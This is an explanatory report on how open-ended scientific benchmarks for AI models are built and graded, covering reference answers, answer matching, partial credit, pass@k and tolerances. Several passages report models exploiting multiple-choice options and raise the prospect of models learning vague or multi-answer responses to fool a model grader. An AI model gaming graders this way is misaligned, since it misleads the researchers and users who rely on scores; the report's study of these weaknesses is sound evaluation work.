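# Evaluating AI answers to open-ended scientific questions: reference answers, partial credit and machine-generated questions

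## What are the parts of a test of open-ended scientific answers?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions together with a procedure for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Older science benchmarks are mostly multiple choice. Newer ones often use *open-ended questions*, which the model must answer in its own words, symbols or numbers. These are closer to what a working scientist asks of a model, but the answers are much harder to mark because a person or program has to read free text and decide whether it is right.

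Much of the shift goes back to AI models' rising scores on one multiple-choice test, GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"). It has 448 four-option questions, which experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts with web access spent over 30 minutes on average and still scored only 34%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA appeared in November 2023, against an expert baseline of 70%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

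Test makers call this *saturation*, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish a good model from a better one. The leaderboard on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) covers a selected subset of 198 questions. On September 1, 2026, its top three models scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a difference of about one and a half questions between first and third place. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

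FrontierScience, a benchmark from OpenAI, was one response. All its questions call for written answers. GPT-5.2, which scored 92% on GPQA, got 77% on the short-answer track and 25% on the track of longer research problems. The questions are different too, so the format alone does not explain the drop. The room for improvement is already shrinking. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the best of them, running GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right.

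AI developers and governments use these scores. OpenAI presents FrontierScience as part of its effort to improve its models on difficult mathematics and science. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience's short-answer track to compare a Chinese model with its American rivals. Across the five models tested, scores ran from 90.4% to 95.5% on GPQA and from 73.5% to 83.0% on the short-answer questions. So the short-answer questions still separate the models somewhat, though each score on them is uncertain by about three points either way. In Britain, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as a milestone that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions.

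Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAIRA*, a methodology from Argonne National Laboratory, that researchers need to know which stages of their work a model can handle and how to decide whether to trust its output. A score helps with that only if they know what went into it, but CAISI complains that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured".

### One question from start to finish

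Here is a question made up for the purpose:

> A stone falls from rest from a height of 20 metres. Ignore air resistance and take g = 9.8 m/s². How fast is the stone moving just before it lands?

The person who writes the question also solves it. The potential energy the stone loses as it falls equals the kinetic energy it gains, so $v = \sqrt{2gh} = \sqrt{392}$, or about 19.8 m/s. The writer stores "19.8 m/s" with the question as the *reference answer*, which the model under test never sees.

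The model receives only the question and writes its *response*, such as a paragraph of working that ends in "v = 14√2 m/s". A *grader* then compares the response with the reference answer and awards credit. Since 14√2 is about 19.799, a competent grader gives the response 1 point out of 1, but a program that only checks whether the two match character for character gives it 0. The benchmark's score is the average credit over all its questions.

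The stone question is *human-authored*. A *semi-synthetic* question is one that a model produces from human seeds, templates or sources and that people check. For example, a teacher might have a language model rewrite the stone question so that someone throws the stone upward from a cliff, then check the new question and its answer. A question is *synthetic* if a model writes both the question and the answer, for example after reading a textbook chapter, and hardly anyone checks them.

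Test questions are written by people, by machines, or by both. FrontierScience's questions came from 42 former science-olympiad medalists or coaches and 45 research scientists. Cappello and colleagues describe AI4S, a multiple-choice set that combines questions from people and machines and uses both to check them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes YourBench as a tool that generates the question and all its options from a document.

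### Two meanings of "open"

The stone question is open only in the sense that the model can write any response, since the correct answer is known. A question can also be open as an open problem in mathematics is, meaning that nobody knows the answer when the test is set. This report calls these questions *unsolved*, and judging answers to them takes different methods.

Papers use "closed-ended" and "open-ended" inconsistently. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, call six physics benchmarks "closed-ended" because every problem has a definite final answer, even though a model has to write that answer out. Xuan (2026), in *REE*, uses "open-ended" for research tasks in which an agent gets up to 12 hours to improve a working solution. These tasks have no final answer to match, so the score depends on how the agent's result compares with an expert's.

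Most benchmarks use questions that are open in form but have known answers, because marking is far easier when somebody already has the answer. Even the research-level problems that Chandra and colleagues collected are of this kind. As far as the team knew, the answers were unpublished, but the physicists who contributed the problems had already solved them. The organizers advised contributors with important new results to publish those directly.

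### The set of correct answers

Chandak and colleagues define the grader's task formally. Let $A_Q$ be the set of all finite texts that correctly answer a question $Q$. The grader must decide whether the model's response $R$ belongs to $A_Q$.

$A_Q$ almost always has more than one member, so a program cannot grade answers simply by comparing them with a single string. For the stone, the set contains "19.8 m/s", "14√2 m/s", "√392 m/s", "1,980 cm/s", "about 71 km/h" and every sentence that gives one of these values. The set's boundary is also unclear. Whether "20 m/s" is correct depends on how much rounding the test allows, which the question does not specify and which cannot be derived from physics.

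Differences in algebra and units are easier to handle, because a program can often work out that two expressions are equal. Notation is harder because, as Chandra and colleagues point out, different agents may choose different symbols for the same physical quantity. A program has to know what each symbol means before it can compare anything. Ordinary language is harder still, because nobody can list every paraphrase of an answer in advance. One sample biology question in FrontierScience asks which process mainly drives a change in how a cell splices a gene, and the reference answer is "RNA polymerase elongation rate". A response that describes how quickly the polymerase moves along the gene has the same content, but the only significant word it shares with the reference answer is "polymerase".

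Other questions have several correct answers that do *not* mean the same thing. A question might ask for a plausible cause of a strange experimental reading when two different causes fit the data. Or it might ask for an example. Chandak and colleagues mention tasks that call for a graph (a network of points and lines) with a certain property, such as containing a closed loop. Checking a graph for a loop is simple, but deciding whether it is the same graph as the stored answer can be much harder. That comparison is also unnecessary, since a different graph with a loop is just as correct.

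Benchmarks store one correct answer $a$, or a handful, and the grader decides whether $R$ means the same as $a$ in the context of $Q$. This replaces the harder problem of deciding from scratch whether $R$ is correct. But it is reliable only when every correct answer is equivalent to a stored one, so it works for the stone example and can fail for the strange reading.

### Graders and their errors

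A grader can be a person, a program or another language model.

Researchers use human graders as the standard for checking the other two, but people are slow. The graders in Chandak and colleagues' study, who had web search and calculators, took more than a minute per response on average, even though the answers were fairly short.

A *rule-based grader* is a program that compares strings, numbers or algebraic expressions by fixed rules. A simple example is Vals AI's program for GPQA, which searches for the words "answer is" or "answer:" and extracts the letter that follows. More elaborate ones manipulate algebra. A *model grader* is a language model that judges whether, or how far, a response is correct. In *answer matching*, the model grader is given the reference answer and judges only whether the response means the same thing. A model grader can also work without a reference answer, but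 then it has to rely on its own scientific knowledge. For long answers, the grader may instead be given a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria that each carry points, as in FrontierScience's research track.

The meaning of a benchmark score depends partly on which grader the benchmark uses. CAISI carefully describes its FrontierScience result as the percentage of short answers that were "model-graded as correct", rather than just "correct". Chandra and colleagues kept language models out of the grading because they would add a source of error. They rewrote their problems so that every symbolic answer became numbers that a program could compare.

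When a response gets no credit, the fault may lie in any of three places. Ansari and colleagues, whose team of physicists went back over apparent failures on those six benchmarks, sort them as follows:

- *Model error.* The question and reference answer are sound and the response is wrong. For the stone, a model forgets the factor of 2, computes $\sqrt{gh}$ and answers 14 m/s.
- *Grader error.* The question and reference answer are sound, the response is correct, and the grader rejects it anyway, as a string comparison rejects 14√2.
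- *Benchmark error.* The question or its reference answer is defective. Perhaps the writer was the one who forgot the factor of 2, and "14 m/s" is now the stored answer.

Grader errors can be as basic as the stone example suggests. PHYBench, one benchmark in the audit, asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that hold up a fourth, each of weight $P$. GPT-5.6 Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. Multiplying the top and bottom by $\sqrt{6}$ gives the reference answer, $\sqrt{6}P/18$, but the benchmark's rule-based grader gave the model zero.

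Deciding what counts as a benchmark error takes more judgment, since every physics question leaves some assumptions unstated. Ansari and colleagues count a missing assumption as a defect only if the intended answer depends on it and a reader could not infer it unambiguously from the question. Their reviewers check the question and reference answer first, and look at the response only if they find no defect in either.

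This scheme covers correct and incorrect responses that got no credit, but incorrect responses can also get credit. If the stored answer for the stone is mistakenly 14 m/s, a model that makes the same mistake as the question's writer gets full marks, and an audit of only the failed responses will miss it.

### From marks to scores

Language models usually give different answers when asked the same thing twice, so testers often put each question to a model several times. Suppose a made-up test has four questions, a model makes four attempts at each, and the grader can award half credit:

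| Question | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lens | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Circuit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

*Accuracy* is the share of questions with a fully correct answer. On attempt 1, only the stone question has one, so accuracy is 25%. On attempt 4, it is 75%. Accuracy can vary this much between attempts by the same model on the same test, which is a good reason not to rely on a single run.

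*Mean@k* is the average accuracy over $k$ attempts. Seven of the 16 cells hold a 1, so mean@4 is 7/16, or 43.75%.

*Pass@k* is the share of questions that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. In four attempts at each question, the model solved the stone, pendulum and lens questions at least once but never the circuit question, so pass@4 is 75%.

*Graded accuracy* gives partial credit, so an answer can earn any value from 0 to 1. The cells add up to 10 out of 16, or 62.5%.

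One table has thus produced 43.75%, 62.5% and 75%, and any of them could appear in a headline as "the score".

Pass@k comes from tests of code writing, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of $k$ programs passes every check. Counted directly like that, it is a noisy measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the estimate that is now common, which *PythonSaga* (2024) also sets out: make $n$ attempts at each question, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average this quantity over the questions:

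$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, picked at random from the $n$, are all wrong. For pass@2, the stone question in the table scores 1 and the circuit question 0. The pendulum question has two wrong attempts, which form one of the six possible pairs, so it scores 5/6. The lens question has three wrong attempts, which form three of the six pairs, so it scores 1/2. The average is 58.3%. Computing $1-(1-p)^k$ from the observed success rate $p$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. For the pendulum question, it gives 0.75 instead of 0.83.

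Mean@k and pass@k suit different users. Pass@4 is the relevant score for someone who can recognize a correct answer, say by running a quick simulation, because they can ask four times and keep any answer that checks out. Someone who has no way to check must accept whichever answer they get, so mean@4 is a better measure for them. Ansari and colleagues report both. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a large expert-written benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol had a mean@4 of 47.3% and a pass@4 of 55.9% before the team corrected any questions or grades.

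## What changes when a model must write its answer instead of picking one?

Suppose the question about the falling stone came with four options: 9.8, 14, 19.8 and 28 m/s. A program could then grade the answer just by comparing letters, but the model would also have a list that contains the right answer, which a scientist with a real question can't provide. The model can square each option and pick the one that gives about 392. If it rounded $g$ to 10 and got 20 m/s, it can take the nearest value. If it made a mistake and got 17 m/s, it can start again because 17 is not on the list.

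In Chandak and colleagues' formal description, a model taking a written test receives a question $Q$ and must produce a member of $A_Q$, the set of correct answers. In a multiple-choice test, the model receives $Q$, one correct answer $a$ and several wrong answers, called *distractors*, and only has to distinguish $a$ from the rest.

Picking the right option is easier than *verification*, which means judging a single proposed answer with nothing to compare it to. Anyone who can verify answers can also pass a multiple-choice test by checking the options one by one. Someone who can pass the test can't necessarily verify answers, because picking the best of four relies on a guarantee that one of them is right. Producing an answer is usually harder than verifying one. If only one answer is correct, even a perfect verifier might have to try an astronomical number of candidates before finding it.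 But when many answers are correct, producing one can be easier than verifying, because any easy example will do, while a verifier has to judge whatever answer it is given.

### Picking the answer without seeing the question

To measure how much the options alone reveal about the answer, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They then tested it on questions it had not trained on.

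| Test | Blind guessing | Options only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 school and college subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version with ten options) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (a model-assisted expansion of GPQA) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |

Some of the clues are obvious once pointed out. One MMLU-Pro question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria, and the correct option is much longer than the other nine. Another asks for a change in entropy, and the correct option is "0" with no units, while the other nine are in joules per kelvin.

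Language models wrote many of the distractors in the newer tests, which seems to make the problem worse. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra options that increased MMLU's choices from four to ten per question. On a version of MMLU with model-written questions and options, the trained picker scored 61%.

These figures show that the clues exist, but not that ordinary models rely on them. Without the special training, the same Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 commonsense questions to detect models that rely on such clues. The 12 models tested did not appear to rely on them when the question was also shown.

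A model can also pick the right option legitimately without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 newer models only the options and read samples of their written reasoning. The models sometimes used superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or guessed the question. When models guessed the question on ARC, a grade-school science test, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they picked the right option, compared with 9% if they picked a wrong one. Working this way takes knowledge and some ingenuity, but it is not the same ability as answering a question without options.

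### What models do with the options

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied when the models saw the answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could reason with the options in view than when they wrote free answers. The rule-based grader was strict about surplus digits, which probably widened the gap somewhat. But when models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options, and then simply chose one, multiple choice remained a good proxy for written performance, so the inflated scores come mainly from reasoning about the options.

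Reasoning models sometimes compute a wrong value and pick the nearest option, but this accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which they were right with options and wrong without them. Better distractors did not reliably stop models from using the options to find the answer. Reasoning models got more help from the options in MMLU-Pro, which its makers designed to be harder, than other models got from those in MMLU.

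Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They removed the options from 670 multiple-choice problems in atmospheric science and asked for a short program that computes the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 94.5% to 60.0%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 80.1% to 49.6%.

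Several things other than the options could cause such a fall, and the team tried to remove them one at a time. To allow for lucky guesses, they replaced each multiple-choice score $p$ with

$$\frac{p-\frac14}{1-\frac14}$$

which turns 25% into zero and leaves 100% alone. They also accepted computed answers within 20% of the reference value. Across six models, a gap of 20 to 39 points remained. They then found defects in 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems and dropped those, which left 12 to 27 points. Having to write code could still hurt weak programmers, but for capable models it made only about three points' difference on another set of problems.

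Dropping the defective templates raised scores on computed answers by 6 to 18 points, but multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6. When the stored answer is wrong, a model that computes the right value is marked wrong, but a model that sees the options can often still pick the expected letter. Multiple choice can therefore hide errors in the benchmark as well as errors by the model. In some responses, the model wrote that its value was not among the options and then selected the closest one.

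### Checking the graders against known results

Removing the answer options brings back the problem of marking free text. To find out which marking method works best, Chandak and colleagues needed answers already known to be right or wrong. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can check reliably.

Raw agreement is a poor measure here. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, a grader that approves everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time. The team therefore used *Scott's pi*, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

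$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1-\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

$P_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p$ and $q$ are the shares of answers that each of the two graders marks correct. Pi is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the grader that approves everything, $p = 0.7$ and $q = 1$, so $P_e = 0.745$ and pi is about −0.18.

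| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Tested model verifies each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A tiny model with the reference answer was a far better judge than a model about 400 times its size without it. This makes sense, since a judge without one more or less has to solve the problem itself.

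The 0.43 comes from a version in which the tested model had to accept the right option and reject every wrong one, each shown on its own. It scored about 50% overall, very close to the 52% from answer matching, but the questions it got right were rather different. A method can therefore give an accurate average score while poorly identifying which questions a model can answer.

The multiple-choice figure needs some care because it compares two separate attempts by the same model, not two gradings of one response, and a model's answers vary from run to run. That doesn't explain all the disagreements, though. Variation alone would produce about as many in each direction, but 85% of them were questions that the model got right with options and wrong in writing.

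Mathematical answers are unusually easy to match, so the team repeated the exercise by hand on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Two of the researchers independently graded about 800 written responses to each test, from four models. On the questions they kept, recent matchers such as DeepSeek V3 agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Models judging without a reference answer did worse, and over 80% of the errors made by the strongest ones came from accepting wrong answers.

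This is good evidence for answer matching, because it shows that models can compare a response with a reference answer about as well as people can. But the study can't establish that the reference answers are true, since the questions were too specialized for the human graders to solve and they relied on the reference answers too.

### Turning old tests into written ones

Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. "Which of the following is correct?" is the extreme case. Others don't specify how specific the answer should be, or have several right answers, only one of which was among the options.

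For MMLU-Pro, Chandak and colleagues first had a model discard questions that depend on the answer options, which reduced the set from roughly 12,000 questions to 5,500. They drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and the two human graders kept the 493 that both considered specific enough and uniquely answerable. The filtering left 126 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. Law, history and psychology lost the most questions, so the converted MMLU-Pro leans toward science and engineering. Other researchers have since reused both sets, for instance in *In-Place Feedback* (2025), a paper on how experts correct a model's answers.

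The findings about answer matching apply only to questions like those kept after filtering, which have one correct answer apart from rewording. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to keep some questions that have more than one. For example, a GPQA question asks which of the listed values could be an energy difference large enough to resolve clearly. Only one option is large enough, but without the options, any value well above $10^{-7}$ electronvolts would be correct, so the converted version stores that condition instead of a single number. GPT-4o sorted and rewrote the questions, so the quality of the conversion depends largely on that model.

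### Lower scores and different rankings

On the 126 remaining GPQA questions, the models that Chandak and colleagues tested scored over 20 points lower when they had to write an answer than when they could pick from options, and the best written score was only 60%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the 60% doesn't show what current models can do.

The order of the 17 models changed too. Small commercial chat models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up when they had to write their answers. Some open-weight models moved down, such as Llama 4 Scout on GPQA and Gemma 3 27B on MMLU-Pro. The change in order matters more than the drop in scores, because people use leaderboards mainly to choose between models.

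Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, repeated the GPQA comparison with models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For the 11 models with results in both formats, mean accuracy fell from 66% when they picked an answer to 51% when they wrote one, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. In the wider test, all 18 models failed 10 of the 79 questions with complete results when they had to write their answers, but there was almost no question that all of them failed when they could see the options.

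Five language models graded the answers by majority vote, with no human check, and some data are missing because responses failed or were cut off. If some of the questions cannot be answered without their options, as Chandak and colleagues found for a third of GPQA Diamond, part of the drop comes from the questions rather than the models. Still, the best model lost 14 points, which suggests that the near-perfect GPQA scores of 2026 are partly due to the multiple-choice format.

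The ranking changes may not generalize. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared multiple-choice and written answers on 850 pairs of responses to news questions. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 70% or 71% without them, but the six chatbots ranked in the same order. The two results are compatible, because rankings are less likely to change among six systems with widely spaced scores than among 17 with similar scores.

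Answer options do not always raise a model's score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), five models scored 9.2 points higher with options on MMLU but 4.8 points lower on a test of social bias, perhaps because the options introduced a stereotype that the models would not have produced on their own. No fixed correction can therefore convert a multiple-choice score into a written-answer score.

### The case for keeping multiple choice

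Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) note in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that multiple choice caught on because it is simple and resembles the exams people take. It is also cheap and reproducible, and developers have little room to dispute the grade when their model's choice doesn't match the answer key.

A written test need not cost more to run than a multiple-choice one. Chandak and colleagues found that models write longer responses when they see options, because they often solve the problem first and then go back over the list if nothing matches. The extra text cost about as much as running a matcher on written answers, and with some matchers the written test was cheaper overall. The main expense is the human work of converting the questions, which a test maker has to do only once.

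Reproducibility has also improved, because anyone can download a matcher such as Qwen3-4B and keep using the same version. Switching between three matchers hardly changed the rankings. Scoring by answer letter can also go wrong. Chen's first program for extracting the letters mis-scored one wordy model, Llama 4 Maverick, by 26 points.

The stronger reason to keep multiple choice is that written answers might fool the matcher, for example by being vague or by giving several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test how the matcher handles such answers. Developers optimize for whatever a benchmark rewards, so some model will probably learn to produce them, whether or not anyone intends it. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting a multiple-choice score alongside the written one, so that a model that excels only when another model grades it attracts suspicion.

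Multiple choice can also be made harder without new questions. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) combines the options from several questions into one long list, and the model must answer every question from that list. This lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score on MMMU-Pro from 51% to 41%. A program can still grade the answers exactly, and lucky guesses become much rarer. But the right answers are still on the list, so a model can work backward from them.

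## How is a reference answer written so that it can be checked?

Without answer options, a grader has little to go by except the reference answer. Most of the work of writing a good reference answer goes into making the question so specific that only one answer fits. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) list the requirements for their 57 problems in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, and other test makers ask for much the same.

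All correct answers must be equivalent, because the benchmark usually stores only one. Chung and colleagues' standard is that an expert who has read the solution should have no objections. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) likewise wanted precise, unambiguous questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, and banned open-ended questions and matters of interpretation. The falling-stone question meets this standard only because it includes a value for $g$ and an instruction to ignore air resistance.

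The question must also state its units and conventions. A convention is a choice that nature doesn't determine, such as which direction counts as positive, and writers easily forget to state the ones they always use. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from Humanity's Last Exam about metal fatigue that requires the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer assumes $10^7$, but engineers use $10^6$ just as often, so a model that assumes $10^6$ gets no credit even if its reasoning is perfect.

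The answer should be easy to check even when it is hard to find, because testers repeat the check for every new model. It should also be hard to guess, since otherwise a correct response is weak evidence that the model can solve the problem. One sample question from Phan and colleagues asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The answer is a small whole number, so a model that knows nothing about hummingbirds has a fair chance of guessing it, but would be much less likely to guess an answer such as 19.8.

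Faulty reasoning can still lead to the right answer, even one that can't be guessed, because two mistakes can cancel out. Yeadon and colleagues examined step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, after removing multiple-choice questions and those that needed only recall. Of the 154 solutions with the right final answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning.

Finally, the answer should be unpublished, so that a model can't get it from a search or from its training data. According to the research group Epoch AI, this is why all the problems in CritPt, a benchmark from more than 50 physicists, are original and unpublished. Wang and colleagues let FrontierScience's writers start from known ideas, but required them to combine or change those ideas enough to make a new problem.

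Meeting all these requirements at once is difficult because a physicist who finds a result that is new, relevant to current research and easy to verify probably wants to publish it.

### Altering a solved calculation

Chandra and colleagues faced this difficulty when they collected the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, released in October 2026. They wanted problems related to current research, with known solutions that were easy to verify, hard to guess and unavailable in the literature or elsewhere. They also asked contributors not to publish their solutions soon, which ruled out most of what the physicists were working on.

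Some contributors sent unpublished results from their notes. More often, contributors changed a parameter in a calculation from one of their recent papers. They can rerun their existing code with the new value, while anyone else has to find the paper, understand it, reconstruct the calculation and then adapt it. Supervisors often give new graduate students exercises of this kind.

One problem asks for the Page time of a black string, a black hole stretched along an extra dimension. The Page time is when the entropy of the radiation from a black hole stops rising. A published paper contains a similar calculation in five-dimensional spacetime, and the problem asks for the four-dimensional answer. The equations have no exact solution, so the solver has to integrate them numerically and take care at endpoints where they become singular. A co-author of the original paper needed about a day to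 solve the problem.

The change of dimension worked as intended. Agents based on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3, both with web access, used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them and got the wrong answer. Copying from the paper would have been enough to solve the original problem.

Changing a parameter in a published problem gives an answer that isn't in the literature, but the method still is. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend an existing result using known techniques. They kept problems that AI could solve because they wanted a representative sample of difficult research calculations.

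### Turning a formula into numbers

Many of the contributors' answers were formulas. To grade them without a language model, Chandra and colleagues assigned numerical values to the quantities in the problem and asked for the resulting number.

One problem concerns axions, hypothetical particles that may make up dark matter. The original question is how quickly axions, both slow ones and those moving close to the speed of light, turn into photons by scattering off electrons in an insulating material. The answer is a formula containing the material's *dielectric function* $\varepsilon$, which describes how the material responds to electric fields.

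A correct formula could look quite different from the stored one. One agent might write the strength of the axion's interaction with light as $g$, and another might use a different constant that is proportional to $1/g$. The version for the benchmark therefore adds a specific material. The imaginary part of $1/\varepsilon$, with its sign reversed, measures how readily a material's electrons absorb an energy $\omega$. If $L(\omega)$ stands for this measure, the chosen material has

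$$L(\omega)=\frac{\pi\omega_p}{2}\,\delta(\omega-\omega_p)$$

The delta function is zero unless $\omega=\omega_p$, so the electrons can absorb energy only in units of $\omega_p$, which is 16.6 electronvolts (eV) in this problem. The other given values are an interaction strength of $10^{-10}$ per gigaelectronvolt, a refractive index of 1.5 and an axion speed of one thousandth of the speed of light. The task is to find the rate for axion masses of 25 eV and 15 eV.

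A slow axion's energy is almost entirely its mass. With a mass of 25 eV, it can give 16.6 eV to the electrons and leave 8.4 eV for the photon. With a mass of 15 eV, it doesn't have enough energy to excite the electrons, so the rate should be zero. The agent returns the two rates in a fixed order, and a program compares them with the stored pair. Zero would be easy to guess, but the agent must also get the first rate right, which isn't easy to guess.

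Throughout the benchmark, Chandra and colleagues gave values for irrelevant quantities as well as relevant ones. Otherwise, the list would be a hint about which quantities belong in the formula.

The conversion leaves part of the original question untested. Both rates are for slow axions, so an agent could get the fast case wrong and still receive full credit. Some other problems lost more of their content. One contributor asked what would happen to an expanding universe if one of its saddle-shaped extra dimensions were replaced by a sphere. In the graded version, the agent answers 1 if a certain kind of expansion survives and 0 if it doesn't, and gives two other numbers. An agent that guesses the 1 or 0 correctly gets as much credit for it as one that understands the reason.

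### Results, and corrections to the experts

Each agent attempted the problems once with web access and once without. It could run its own code both times.

| Model running the agent | With web access | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 50% |
| GLM-5.3 | 42% | 52% |

One problem is worth two percentage points, so Astra leads Opus by three problems when both have web access. Astra failed three more problems without web access than with it, two of them because it wrongly declared them impossible. Chandra and colleagues consider the differences between the two conditions too small to distinguish from chance. They think the models have memorized much of the physics literature, because many problems depend on formulas that the agents without web access could not look up.

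GLM's higher score without the web comes mostly from four linked problems, in which each step builds on the last. GLM solved all four without web access, but with it made an early sign error and failed them all. On the other 46 problems, it solved 21 with the web and 22 without.

Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then checked with the contributors and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts had corrected these, Astra turned out to be right in every one of those cases. Audits of other benchmarks have found faulty reference answers too, but these errors are notable because specialists made them on their own topics and a model's differing answers exposed them. A second expert solving each problem independently might have caught some of them earlier. For FrontierScience, at least one other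 expert reviewed each question, answer and solution before it entered the set.

### How close is close enough?

When the answer is a number, the test maker has to choose a tolerance. A common rule accepts a response $x$ if it is within a fraction $\tau$ of the reference answer $a$:

$$|x-a|\le\tau\,|a|$$

With $\tau$ at 1%, the accepted range for the stone runs from about 19.60 to just under 20 m/s, so a model that rounds to 20 narrowly fails. The tolerance should be wide enough to cover legitimate differences in rounding and method, but narrower than the effect of any likely mistake. This rule also allows no deviation when the right answer is zero, as for the lighter axion, so a fixed margin works better there.

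TheoPhysEval's tolerances vary widely. Three problems about particles on a lattice require roughly 1% accuracy, while one in particle physics requires each decimal value to be correct to within $5\times10^{-11}$.

A problem with a tighter tolerance has to specify more conventions. One problem asks for the electronic structure of boron and magnesium atoms. Physicists have two standard formulas for an effect called electron correlation, and their results differ by more than the problem's tolerance, so the contributor specifies which one to use. With a looser tolerance, either formula would give an acceptable answer, but some wrong calculations might also be accepted.

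Tolerances don't help when good methods disagree by as much as a serious mistake would change the result, as is often the case with rough estimates. If two careful scientists' estimates of how much carbon a forest will absorb can differ by a factor of three, a grader that accepts both will also accept an estimate from someone who forgot a factor of two.

### Several acceptable answers

Sometimes a question has a few correct answers that are not equivalent, and the test maker can store them all. Chandra and colleagues did this for two problems when an automated analysis, done after the final runs, showed that they had left some conventions open. One problem asks for a series that adds up to π but doesn't specify a whole number $N$ that determines which series the method produces. The answer key now accepts the results for $N=1$ and $N=2$ because the agents chose those values. The other problem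 doesn't specify how to normalize certain quantities, and the grading also allows for the agents' choices.

This was fair to the five agents in the study, but a later model might reasonably use $N=3$, and the program would mark it wrong. Chandra and colleagues recommend a manual check in such cases.

A list of acceptable answers works only if someone can write them all down, which excludes most questions that ask for a design, a hypothesis or an example. One TheoPhysEval problem shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. The stored solution is an unusual equation with fractional derivatives and a time delay, but other equations also fit the curve. Chandra and colleagues would have accepted any equation that gave a good visual fit, but no agent found one. This was the only problem that Astra failed with web access.

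### Answers in words or code

Reference answers in FrontierScience's olympiad track are a single number or algebraic expression for physics and chemistry, and usually a short phrase for biology. Wang and colleagues included more physics and chemistry than biology because questions whose answers are checkable numbers or expressions were easier to write in those subjects. The answer format thus affects which sciences a test covers and which questions it can include within each science. A short phrase is enough to name the process that controls a gene, but not to explain how several processes interact or how strong the evidence is for each.

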